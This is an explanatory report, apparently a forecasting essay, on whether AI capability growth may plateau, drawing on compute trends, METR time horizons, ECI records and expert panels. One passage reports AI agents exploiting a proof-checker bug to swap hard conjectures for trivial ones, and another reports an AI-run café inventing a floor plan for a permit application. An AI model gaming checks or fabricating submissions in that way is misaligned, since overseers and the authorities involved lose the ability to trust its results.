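All growth rates here are logarithmic. If computation grows half as fast, horizons also grow half as fast. In a version that also counts researchers' labour, with staff numbers growing as before, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, the 50% time horizon reaches one month of work in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon gets there seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them must happen after the slowdown. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, shows how sensitive such dates are to the growth rate. If horizons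 took twice as long to double, the one-month horizon would arrive 4.8 years later, while halving every measured horizon would delay it by only 0.6 years.

Whitfill and colleagues checked their model by comparing AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. Horizons rose with training computation in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, but the line flattened slightly for the largest models. If that flattening is real, the delays would be longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

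The projected dates are already out of date because they extend the older, slower trend. If the best models can now do about forty hours of work and horizons double every four months, they will reach one month, or 167 working hours, around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. But the formula can still be applied to the recent rates:

| Growth in computation | Possible cause | Time for horizons to double |
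|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | OpenAI's recent growth continues | 4 months |
| 2.5-fold a year | Leading companies grow only as fast as chip production | 6 months |
| 1.3-fold a year | Spending stops rising, but chips keep improving | 21 months |

With 2.5-fold growth, horizons would still double faster than in METR's original seven-month trend. Only the last case is clearly a plateau, and progress continues even there. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because companies could keep training new models and doing research with a fixed amount of computation.

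The formula may tie progress too closely to computation. Horizon doubling times fell from about seven months to four, even though OpenAI's fourfold growth in computation was no faster than the growth in training computation over the previous decade. Something else, probably reinforcement learning, sped up progress. Another new method could offset a slowdown in computation, but without one, progress could slow more than the table implies. The model also assumes there will be no software intelligence explosion.

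### Why the odds may peak before about 2030

Some forecasters think transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, is most likely to arrive while inputs are still growing unusually fast. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, calls 2028 to 2032 a potential "make-or-break" period. Wiblin argues that AI companies have grown partly by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from other uses, and that there will be little left to take by 2032. The next step up might then be a single model that costs $1 trillion or $10 trillion to train.

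An invented example shows the effect on a forecast. Suppose every tenfold increase in computation has a 20% chance of producing transformative AI:

- At fourfold growth, the chance is about 13% a year.
- At 2.5-fold growth, it is 8.5% a year.
- At 1.3-fold growth, it is 2.5% a year.

If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, it would take six years to match four years of growth at the present rate, and at 1.3-fold a year it would take 21. A forecaster who reasons this way should expect a long wait if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s.

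The argument shows only that the yearly chance of transformative AI should fall after 2030 if growth in inputs slows, not that transformative AI is likely before then. It also assumes that progress depends on those inputs. Better algorithms could arrive in any year, although companies with less computation for experiments might find fewer. And if AI has started to raise economic output substantially by 2030, investors may be able to pay for another round of growth in inputs.

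### Running out of training data

Developers' need for human-written text is growing faster than the supply. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that suitable text could run out within this decade. Making models larger would then improve them less, because there would be too little new text to train them on.

Developers can use models to generate more training data, but training a model repeatedly on its own unselected output can make it worse. A better approach is to spend extra computation on many attempts at a problem, keep the good ones and train the next model on them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in a similar way, by playing against itself and learning from moves it had found through search. Simulated environments and records of AI agents at work can also provide training data.

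These remedies use more computation to make up for a shortage of data, and they work best where a computer can separate good attempts from bad ones. A data shortage is therefore unlikely to stop progress in mathematics or programming soon. It could matter much more in fields where selecting good examples still takes expert judgement.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the two methods behind reasoning models would soon give poor returns. According to Wiblin's summary, Ord estimated in one analysis that reinforcement learning might use computation only a millionth as efficiently as learning to predict text.

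A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every word. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may write hundreds of pages and get feedback only on whether its final answer was right. That feedback carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time. It also doesn't show which step led to the success or failure.

The first increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total computation used in training. If text prediction takes 100 units of computation and reinforcement learning takes 1, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once both take 100 units, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which include reinforcement learning, have begun to use as much computation as text prediction or more, so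 the increases that add little to the total are mostly over.

METR's time horizons kept doubling about every four months in 2026, although Ord's argument alone implies that progress should have slowed. Companies may have improved their reinforcement learning or gained more from other parts of training. Wiblin had allowed for this in January, noting that returns to each method eventually fall but that companies have so far found another one to scale up.

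Ord's other concern was the time models spend thinking before they answer. In Wiblin's January account, more than two-thirds of the gains from reasoning models came from longer thinking. Companies pay for that computation every time someone uses the model, and the world did not have enough chips to increase thinking time by another factor of 10 or 100 for ordinary use. Some AI agents already seemed to cost about as much per hour as a human software engineer.

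By July, Wiblin had partly withdrawn this argument in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that completing METR's tasks with AI had consistently cost about 3% as much as human labour, even as the tasks got longer. Models were thinking for longer mainly because they were doing bigger tasks.

If AI does a task for 3% of what a person would cost, a company could spend about thirty times more on an important task before AI cost as much as a person. That could bring a one-off gain, though extra thinking also has diminishing returns. The 3% figure comes from one analysis of one set of tasks. It measures only the cost per task, so there could still be too few chips for all the tasks people want done.

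### Skills that a computer cannot check

Progress could also stall on work that is hard to score for reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI time horizons are about twenty times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, which are already fairly well specified. The author had expected them to be only about four times longer.

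The effect on overall progress depends on how much training on checkable tasks improves other skills. If there is little spillover, AI could become superhuman at programming but stay mediocre at running a company or choosing what to research. That would weaken the feedback loop from AI doing AI research. If the spillover is large, more training in mathematics and programming might be enough to improve everything else. Wiblin considers this one of the main unresolved disagreements about AI timelines and knows of no public measurement that settles it.

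AI does poorly on tests that resemble running a business, but it is improving. In the simulation Vending-Bench 2, models start with $500 and run a vending machine. The best results rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 within a year, but the test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. The company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. It hired staff and arranged electricity, but invented a floor plan for a permit application and sometimes failed to order food. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, though many cafés run by people also fail.

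Nobody knows whether these skills are improving more slowly than programming, because the tests have no common scale. Redwood Research estimates that the time horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies is a third to a half of the horizon on METR's tasks, and does not think the gap is growing quickly. If the gap is widening, as Naam argues, a partial stall may already have begun, with rapid gains in mathematics and programming hiding it.

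Even automatic checks can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, though some objected and tried to alert the organisers. If developers can't build reliable checks as fast as models learn to exploit them, further training may make models better at cheating rather than at the tasks they are meant to learn.

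### A plateau below, at or above human level

The consequences of a plateau depend on how capable AI is when progress stalls. Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly median human ability across a very broad range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as the ability to outperform thousands of experts working together for years.

If progress stopped below AGI, people would still have to do the work that AI could not, but AI would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and software would cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that takes $1 billion of computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years and about $1,000 in ten. Many people could then afford as much computation as OpenAI used for the Navier–Stokes equations.

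AI progress might plateau near human level because of what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. On this hypothesis, models can recombine the concepts in human writing but can't form fundamentally new ones. For example, a model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity. The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can go well beyond published work, but Genewein and colleagues regard proving theorems mostly as exploration within existing concepts.

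Groups of AI systems might surpass human level even if individual systems stopped there. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run a thousand times as many copies of a system after three years, if each copy still needed the same computation. The copies could divide up problems and work much faster than people, so a large group might become superintelligent. But similar copies may make similar mistakes, and researchers don't yet know which problems such groups can solve better than one system can.

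A plateau above human level would be hard to recognise. Tests that people write and score would reach their limits first, so flat scores could mean either that progress had stopped or that the tests were too easy. AI might also have to wait for physical experiments, which take time however fast it thinks.

### Deliberate pacing

Governments or companies could also slow AI progress on purpose. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the public delay was short, and a cancelled release does not necessarily slow research inside the company.

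On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a broader form of pacing, in which AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would rise over time. Such an agreement could produce a series of temporary plateaus.

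A panel of forecasters at the Swift Centre gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, whether voluntary or required by law, would delay TED-AI by a year or more (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*). TED-AI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the best available estimate of the effect of deliberate pacing.

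The forecasters disagreed much more about the details. Four of them gave a 25 to 30% chance that the US government would cause a delay of at least one month, while four others gave 55 to 70%. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay caused by pacing would reach two years ranged from 17% to 80%. Much of this disagreement was about how soon China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and whether the two countries could reach a deal.

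Many forecasts of AI progress leave out pacing. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, assumes no more pacing than in the recent past in its November 2026 forecasts. When Oscar added the panel's estimates to those forecasts, the median dates for TED-AI became seven to nine months later. That shift is close to the panel's mean delay of about eight months, which is well above its median of about four because the panel gave some probability to very long delays.

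A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown estimates what would happen under that condition. A forecast of what will actually happen has to include the chance of pacing:

overall chance = chance without pacing × P(no pacing) + chance with pacing × P(pacing)

Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI an 80% chance of arriving by a certain date without a delay of a year or more, and a 40% chance with one. If the chance of such a delay is 19%, the panel's figure, the overall chance is 0.81 × 80% + 0.19 × 40%, or about 72%. Two people who give forecasts of 80% and 72% may therefore agree about the technology. If a law stops development for two years, the 80% forecast doesn't apply because it assumed no such delay, but the 72% forecast still counts because it included that possibility. Forecasts of a plateau need the same distinction, because a legal pause and a technical limit could look the same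 on the ECI.

Pacing may also depend on how fast AI improves, which isn't included in Oscar's calculation. Rapid progress could frighten governments into acting, but it would also leave them less time to pass laws. Oscar expects the lack of time to matter more, and the forecasters who thought government-mandated pacing less likely tended to expect TED-AI sooner. If so, pacing would make late arrival dates later but barely change the chance of a very early arrival.

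## Have recent model releases made a plateau less likely?

If a technical limit had already stopped AI progress, the first signs should appear in new releases. Since late 2024, several disappointing releases and reports have led observers to conclude that progress had stalled. Each time, the ECI record rose again within months. This history is strong evidence that a plateau has not already begun, but much weaker evidence about whether one might start in 2028.

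### Claims of a wall, 2024 to 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and had since left, told Reuters that the gains from enlarging the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, had plateaued. Sam Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall".

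OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. In Epoch AI's data it scored 137.6, five points below o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. The reports were therefore right that a bigger text-predicting model would no longer lead the field. But they were poor evidence of a general plateau, because reinforcement learning was already raising the top score. GPT-4.5 also scored about two points above the trend line for models without reasoning training, so the older method was still bringing some gains.

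GPT-5 caused much wider disappointment in August 2025. In *GPT-5*, an essay on the launch, the forecaster Peter Wildeford recalls that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each a striking advance on the previous model. But OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users had already seen most of the improvement. GPT-5's score was almost exactly on the trend line, 24 points above GPT-4's but only 3 above o3's.

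80,000 Hours (2026) says many journalists and academics believed that GPT-5 was a failure and that progress had more or less stopped. People who follow AI closely became more cautious too. During 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for strong AGI from July 2031 to November 2033.

The record kept rising after each disappointment:

| Claim or disappointment | ECI record at the time | Record six months later | Gain |
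|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about Orion, November 2024 | 137 | 147 | 10 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 143 | 150 | 7 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150 | 156 | 6 |

At 14 points a year, six months of ordinary progress is 7 points, so none of these periods was unusually slow.

The index contains one stretch that looked like a plateau, which came before the claims that progress had hit a wall. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, the longest run of any model according to Bogaart and colleagues, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points. By May 2024, the record had risen just 2.6 points in fourteen months. As with METR's time horizons, a rapid rise soon followed the slow stretch, beginning with o1-mini four months later.

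Opinion swung back at the end of 2025, for reasons the ECI hardly reflected. Wiblin recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October and said two months later that they were transforming his profession. The model that changed many programmers' minds was Claude Opus 4.5. Its ECI was 150, the same as that of GPT-5, released in August, but its time horizon was about twice as long. Wiblin thinks the chance of a mistake at each step had fallen enough that programmers could hand the model a well-specified task more quickly than they could do it themselves. A steady improvement had crossed a threshold, much as in the earlier cases in mathematics.

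### No plateau, but no jump either

Greenblatt drew a more careful conclusion from GPT-5 than most critics did. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, because training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not brought the large jump he had thought possible. He cut his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%.

These figures imply that his probability for the four years in between rose from 25% to 30%. He now thought a jump was less likely and steady progress over a longer period more likely. Greenblatt also said that progress on or slightly above the trend was evidence against AI having reached the top of an S-curve shortly after GPT-4. The same year of results can therefore make both a jump and a plateau less likely.

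He still thought a slowdown was plausible. Returns to reinforcement learning might diminish if companies kept applying it to the same underlying language model, and GPT-5's underlying model was probably not much better than those of its predecessors. He also noted that the data fitted a single step up at o3, followed by progress closer to the historical rate. His central forecast was that time horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years, but they have grown faster than that.

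In the comments on Redwood Research's blog, a reader objected that Greenblatt was reading too much into GPT-5, since OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest and cheapest model possible rather than show the best it could build. Greenblatt replied that GPT-5 had prompted him to write, but that most of his update came from the rest of the year. A year of releases from several companies is better evidence, because commercial choices can distort a single release much more easily.

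### Record-setting releases since August 2025

The table lists the models that raised the ECI record. The last column compares each score with Epoch AI's trend line on the release date. Gains are based on unrounded scores where Epoch AI published them.

| Model | Release | Time since last record | ECI | Gain | Compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 58 days | 150.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 below |
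| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 61 days | 150.3 | 0.3 | 2.2 below |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 42 days | 153.1 | 2.8 | 1.0 below |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 23 days | 155.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 above |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 days | 156.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 below |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 28 days | 158.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 above |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 49 days | 161.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 above |
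| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 47 days | 162.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 above |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 3 months | 166 | About 3.5 | About on trend |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | About 2 months | 174 | About 8 | About 6 above |

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's figures. Anthropic released it at about the same time as GPT-6 Astra, so it may have held the record briefly. The last two rows are less exact than the others because Epoch AI changed its statistical method, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, after Fable 5.2, and Hong reports that these two models now top the index.

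The scores up to June are close to the line partly because Epoch AI fitted the line to them. GPT-6 Astra is a fairer test because it came out after the fit, and it scored about what the line predicted.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are missing from the table because neither set an ECI record. But METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in ten weeks. A forecaster who watched only the ECI would have missed the advance that programmers noticed most. The table can't show the gain in time horizon for every model because METR has published too few estimates, and their uncertainty intervals are too wide.

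Progress slowed noticeably twice. The record rose by only 0.3 points in the 103 days between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, when pessimism about AI was at its height. After Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Epoch AI lists twenty more models up to mid-August, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but none set a record. By late August the record was 2.5 points below the trend line, though still within the prediction interval. GPT-6 Astra then brought the record back up to the trend line.

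### More launches, smaller steps

Developers now set records more often, which gives an impression of faster progress. Up to June 2026, however, the steps had become smaller in almost the same proportion:

| Period | New records | Average wait | Average gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 (o1-mini) to August 2025 (GPT-5) | 5 | 66 days | 2.7 points | 14.8 points |
| August 2025 (GPT-5) to June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | 7 | 44 days | 1.8 points | 14.9 points |

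The time between releases and the average gain per release both fell by about a third, so the yearly rate of improvement hardly changed. Most of these gains are smaller than the uncertainty in a single score. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, for example, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. A forecaster therefore learns more from the gain over six months or a year than from any one release.

The number of launches is even weaker evidence against a plateau. While GPT-4 held the record, developers released about fifty other models that appear in Epoch AI's data. Many were small models that anyone could download, and their makers were not trying to beat GPT-4. Other launches mainly offer lower prices. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 arrived on 22 September, a few weeks after Fable 5.1. Anthropic charged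 20% less per token than for Opus 5 and said typical work would cost about 40% less.

Competition also affects when companies release models. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026. In July, xAI released Grok 4.5 one day before new models from both OpenAI and Meta. Rival research teams are unlikely to finish on the same day by chance, so the companies probably chose their dates with each other in mind. A company that hurries a release to match a rival makes progress look faster for a month, and its next release may then look disappointing.

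Companies also hold models back. In July 2025, Altman announced that an experimental OpenAI system had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to a reader who quoted the statement on Redwood Research's blog, he added that OpenAI would not release a model that strong for many months. When critics called GPT-5 proof of a plateau a few weeks later, it was already behind OpenAI's own research. Holding models back could also hide a slowdown, because a company with a stock of unreleased models could keep publishing better ones for a while after its research had slowed.

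Progress may also speed up and slow down as companies train very large models from scratch. Wiblin attributes the jump in capabilities with Claude Mythos Preview to the model's size, rumoured to be five times that of the previous generation. The model seemed to bring six months of progress in three, and progress over the next two months was back at the old rate. Wiblin expects each leading company to train a very large model from scratch every year or two. If so, progress could seem to be accelerating just after each such model and reaching a plateau in the slower months before the next.

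Rankings can't settle the question either. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55. These scores show a close race between Anthropic and OpenAI, but subtracting older scores from them would not give the rate of progress, because Artificial Analysis had just added two benchmarks, upgraded three and removed others. It launched a separate index to track capability over time.

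### How far should good releases move a forecast?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much an on-trend period should lower the probability of a plateau:

odds of a plateau afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if there is a plateau) / P(evidence if the trend continues)

The probabilities in this example are illustrative. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster thought there was a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) that a plateau had begun. If the trend continues, a three-month period has an 80% chance of showing an on-trend gain, since there could be a lull like the one after GPT-5. If a plateau has begun, the chance is 30%, since noisy scores or a stock of unreleased models could still produce such a gain.

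One on-trend quarter multiplies the odds by 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375. The odds fall from 0.33 to 0.125, and the probability falls from 25% to 11%. The effect of further good quarters depends on whether they are new evidence:

| On-trend quarters | Probability of a plateau, if independent | If they count as one piece of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 2% | 11% |

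The first three quarters of 2026 were close to this example. The ECI record rose by 3.5, 3.9 and about 3.5 points, compared with the 3.5 points a quarter expected from the trend of 14 points a year.

The quarters are not fully independent, because one big training run can lead to several releases and all the models take many of the same tests. But OpenAI and Anthropic both set records in this period, so a single training run can't account for all the records. The right answer is therefore lower than 11% if the other inputs are sound.

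Recent releases could be weaker evidence against a plateau if companies had a stock of unreleased models. Suppose that, in a plateau, the three quarters can be on trend only if companies have enough unreleased models to cover all of them, and that there is a 30% chance that they do. If the trend continues, each quarter independently has an 80% chance of being on trend, so the chance that all three are is 0.8³, or 51%. The probability of a plateau then falls only from 25% to 16%. But companies would have had to hold back most of a year's progress, and they have strong commercial reasons not to.

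Claude Fable 5.2 makes a current plateau less likely, because a gain of about 8 points in two months would be very surprising if progress had stalled. But this is only one score, and forecasters who notice it only because it is so high will tend to overestimate the trend.

The answer also depends on which abilities are supposed to have plateaued. Naam thinks AI's performance on messy practical work is falling further behind its benchmark scores. The ECI is a poor test of progress on such work, because scores on well-specified tasks could rise whether or not practical ability does. Suppose the chance of an on-trend quarter on the ECI is 80% if practical ability is still improving and 70% if it is not. Three independent on-trend quarters would then lower a 25% probability of a practical plateau only to 18%.

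### A plateau that starts later

Good releases are evidence about the present. A forecaster who is certain that progress hasn't stalled yet, but sees a 10% chance each year that it will, should expect the following:

- a 10% chance of a plateau within one year
- 19% within two years
- 27% within three years
- 34% within four years

The last figure is 1 − 0.9⁴. If the forecaster also allows for a plateau that has already begun, the four-year figure changes much less than the current one:

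| View of the evidence | A plateau has already begun | One begins within four years, or already has |
|---|---|---|
| Before the three quarters | 25% | 51% |
| Three quarters count as one piece of evidence | 11% | 42% |
| Three quarters are independent | 2% | 36% |

On the most favourable reading, the recent releases reduce the chance that AI capabilities are currently on a plateau by more than nine tenths, but they reduce the chance of a plateau within four years by less than a third.

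Recent releases do provide a little evidence about the yearly risk of a stall. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 30% a year. The chance of nine months without a stall is 92% at the lower rate and 77% at the higher one. After such a period, the forecaster's average estimate of the yearly risk falls from 20% to 19%. Ruling out the higher rate would take several years of steady progress.

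The risk of a plateau could also rise, because growth in chips and investment may slow from the late 2020s, and we can't tell from today's releases how that would affect progress. Future progress may also depend on a method that nobody has found yet, since companies have so far kept up the pace by moving to a new method whenever returns fell. Todd predicted in March 2025 that text prediction, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software for agents would all keep bringing gains through 2028, and reports that so far they have. This is better evidence that current methods will keep working than that companies will find a new one.

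Wiblin adds that current methods may never produce some of the abilities required for general intelligence, such as learning a new skill from very few examples or making original leaps in research. If so, scores could follow the trend for years before the lack of these abilities began to hold AI back.

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limitation found in one model is evidence only about that model on that date, while a demonstrated ability lasts because later models add to it. They say that since 2019 new models have overcome measured limitations within months, but they accept that the trend could stop. Current failures are therefore weak evidence of a plateau, though past progress doesn't guarantee that new models will overcome the next limitation as quickly.

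### Forecasters who changed their minds

Very few forecasters publish a probability of a plateau, so there is little direct evidence of how recent releases have changed it. One exception is *AGI Progress Journal*, an individual's running log of forecasts. After METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the log's probability of "slowdown but progress" fell from 10% to 8%, and its probability of "punctuated equilibrium", a scenario it associates with a plateau, fell from 3% to 2%.

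The forecaster's stated reason was that Opus 4.6's time horizon, then estimated at 14.5 hours, was the largest single jump in the record. The forecaster counted a weaker result for GPT-5.3 as evidence the other way, but judged that Opus 4.6 outweighed it. The combined probability of the two slower scenarios fell from 13% to 10%, a drop of about 25% in their odds. In the Bayesian example above, one good quarter cut the odds by more than 60%, so this forecaster treated the new result as fairly weak evidence. The forecaster also mentioned an S-curve fit with a possible ceiling at about 410 hours, far above any horizon that METR had measured. These figures carry little authority because they are one person's judgement.

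Better-known forecasters have instead published earlier dates for particular milestones. In 2026 Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, more than reversing a cut he had made in August 2025. He wrote on Redwood Research's blog that he now expected much stronger AI performance on very large software tasks that are easy to check.

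In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Both cited the results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's new set of tasks, so part of the change came from better measurement of progress that had already happened.

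In November the same group moved much further, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic rather than a public release. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people are overreacting. He argues that much of the shift corrects an earlier failure to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. By Bayes' rule, news that a forecaster fully expected should not change the forecast. In July, Wiblin applied this to METR's time horizons, which had kept doubling every four months as expected, and did not count the news as a reason to shorten the forecast.

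An earlier median date doesn't necessarily mean a lower probability of a plateau. Wiblin's expected date for AGI moved about a year closer during the first half of 2026, mostly because useful agents, revenue and faster research at Anthropic came sooner than expected. Wiblin still saw a real chance that a slower path would last until the mid-2030s. Even Lifland and colleagues' forecast leaves a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI doesn't arrive before 2028. That includes both a plateau and progress that is merely slower than they expect, and they don't say how likely each is.

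## What chances do expert panels give to rapid and slow progress?

Two large surveys have asked experts about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. One is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The other, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), covered economists, AI specialists and the public. LEAP's experts gave rapid progress 23% and the economists gave it 14%. Neither figure is quite a probability of rapid progress, and the slow scenario in these surveys is not a plateau.

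### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and its first results. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts, and most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence services.

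Participants receive a new survey every month for three years. They give numerical forecasts and explain their reasoning. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see whether individuals change their minds, which was not possible with most earlier surveys. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2061 to 2047 between two surveys of AI researchers. They say it is unclear whether researchers had learned something or were following an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years in the future.

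The panel's professions hardly differ in their forecasts. When the institute compared pairs of expert groups on questions about the speed of AI progress, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The disagreement is between individual experts, and it accounted for 51% of the variation on questions where people could express their uncertainty. The other 49% came from each expert's own uncertainty.

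### Three scenarios for 2030

The institute wrote a long description of each scenario. Both surveys used much the same versions, which include these examples:

| Field | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or even days |
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do half of those that take a person a day | AI can do almost all of those that take five days | AI surpasses every freelance engineer |
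| Robots | Unload the dishwasher in some homes | Do the dishes as quickly as people | Help in any home or factory |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. A capability counts only if AI can do the work about as reliably as a professional in 2025, at the same cost or less. Progress could differ between fields, for example slow in robotics and rapid in software, so panellists had to choose the scenario that matched best overall.

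The first row below gives LEAP's results from summer 2025. The other rows come from Karger and colleagues, who ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI industry and policy professionals | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

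All five groups considered rapid progress the least likely outcome. Their forecasts differ greatly from those of AI company leaders, several of whom had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

Individual forecasts varied widely around these averages. The middle half of the AI professionals gave the slow scenario a probability between 16.5% and 60%. Among economists, the average for rapid progress was 14% but the median was 10%, so a minority with high estimates raised the average.

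The second survey also had a very low response rate, about 3%. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to a survey that took eight hours on average, and 147 finished it. They kept the 121 who met their criteria, including 69 economists. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues corrected for experience and location, but people willing to spend eight hours on AI forecasts may still think differently about AI from those who weren't.

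It is hard to tell from these economists' growth forecasts what they expect from AI itself. They predicted annual US growth of 2.5% in the late 2020s overall, and only 3.3% if AI progress is rapid. Someone who forecasts ordinary growth may still expect AI to surpass people at most work by 2030.

### A share of votes is not a probability

LEAP asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress that had occurred. The first release of Murphy and colleagues' paper reported the answers as the average expert's chance of each scenario, although LEAP had not asked panellists how likely each one was.

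The pseudonymous critic titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the two can differ. Even if progress is rapid, some panellists will probably choose another scenario, and if it isn't, some may choose "rapid" anyway. The share a forecaster should expect is

expected share = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the probability of rapid progress, h is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and f is the share that would choose it if it didn't. If a forecaster thinks p is 20%, h is 90% and f is 15%, the expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is 18% + 12%, or 30%, which is one and a half times the forecaster's probability of rapid progress.

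The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. According to titotal, the institute uses squared error, so a forecaster does best by giving the expected share, here 30%. Under absolute error, a forecaster with the same beliefs about AI would do best by answering 15%, the share they think most likely.

The formula can be reversed to see which probability of rapid progress would lie behind an answer of 23%:

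| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it otherwise | Implied probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
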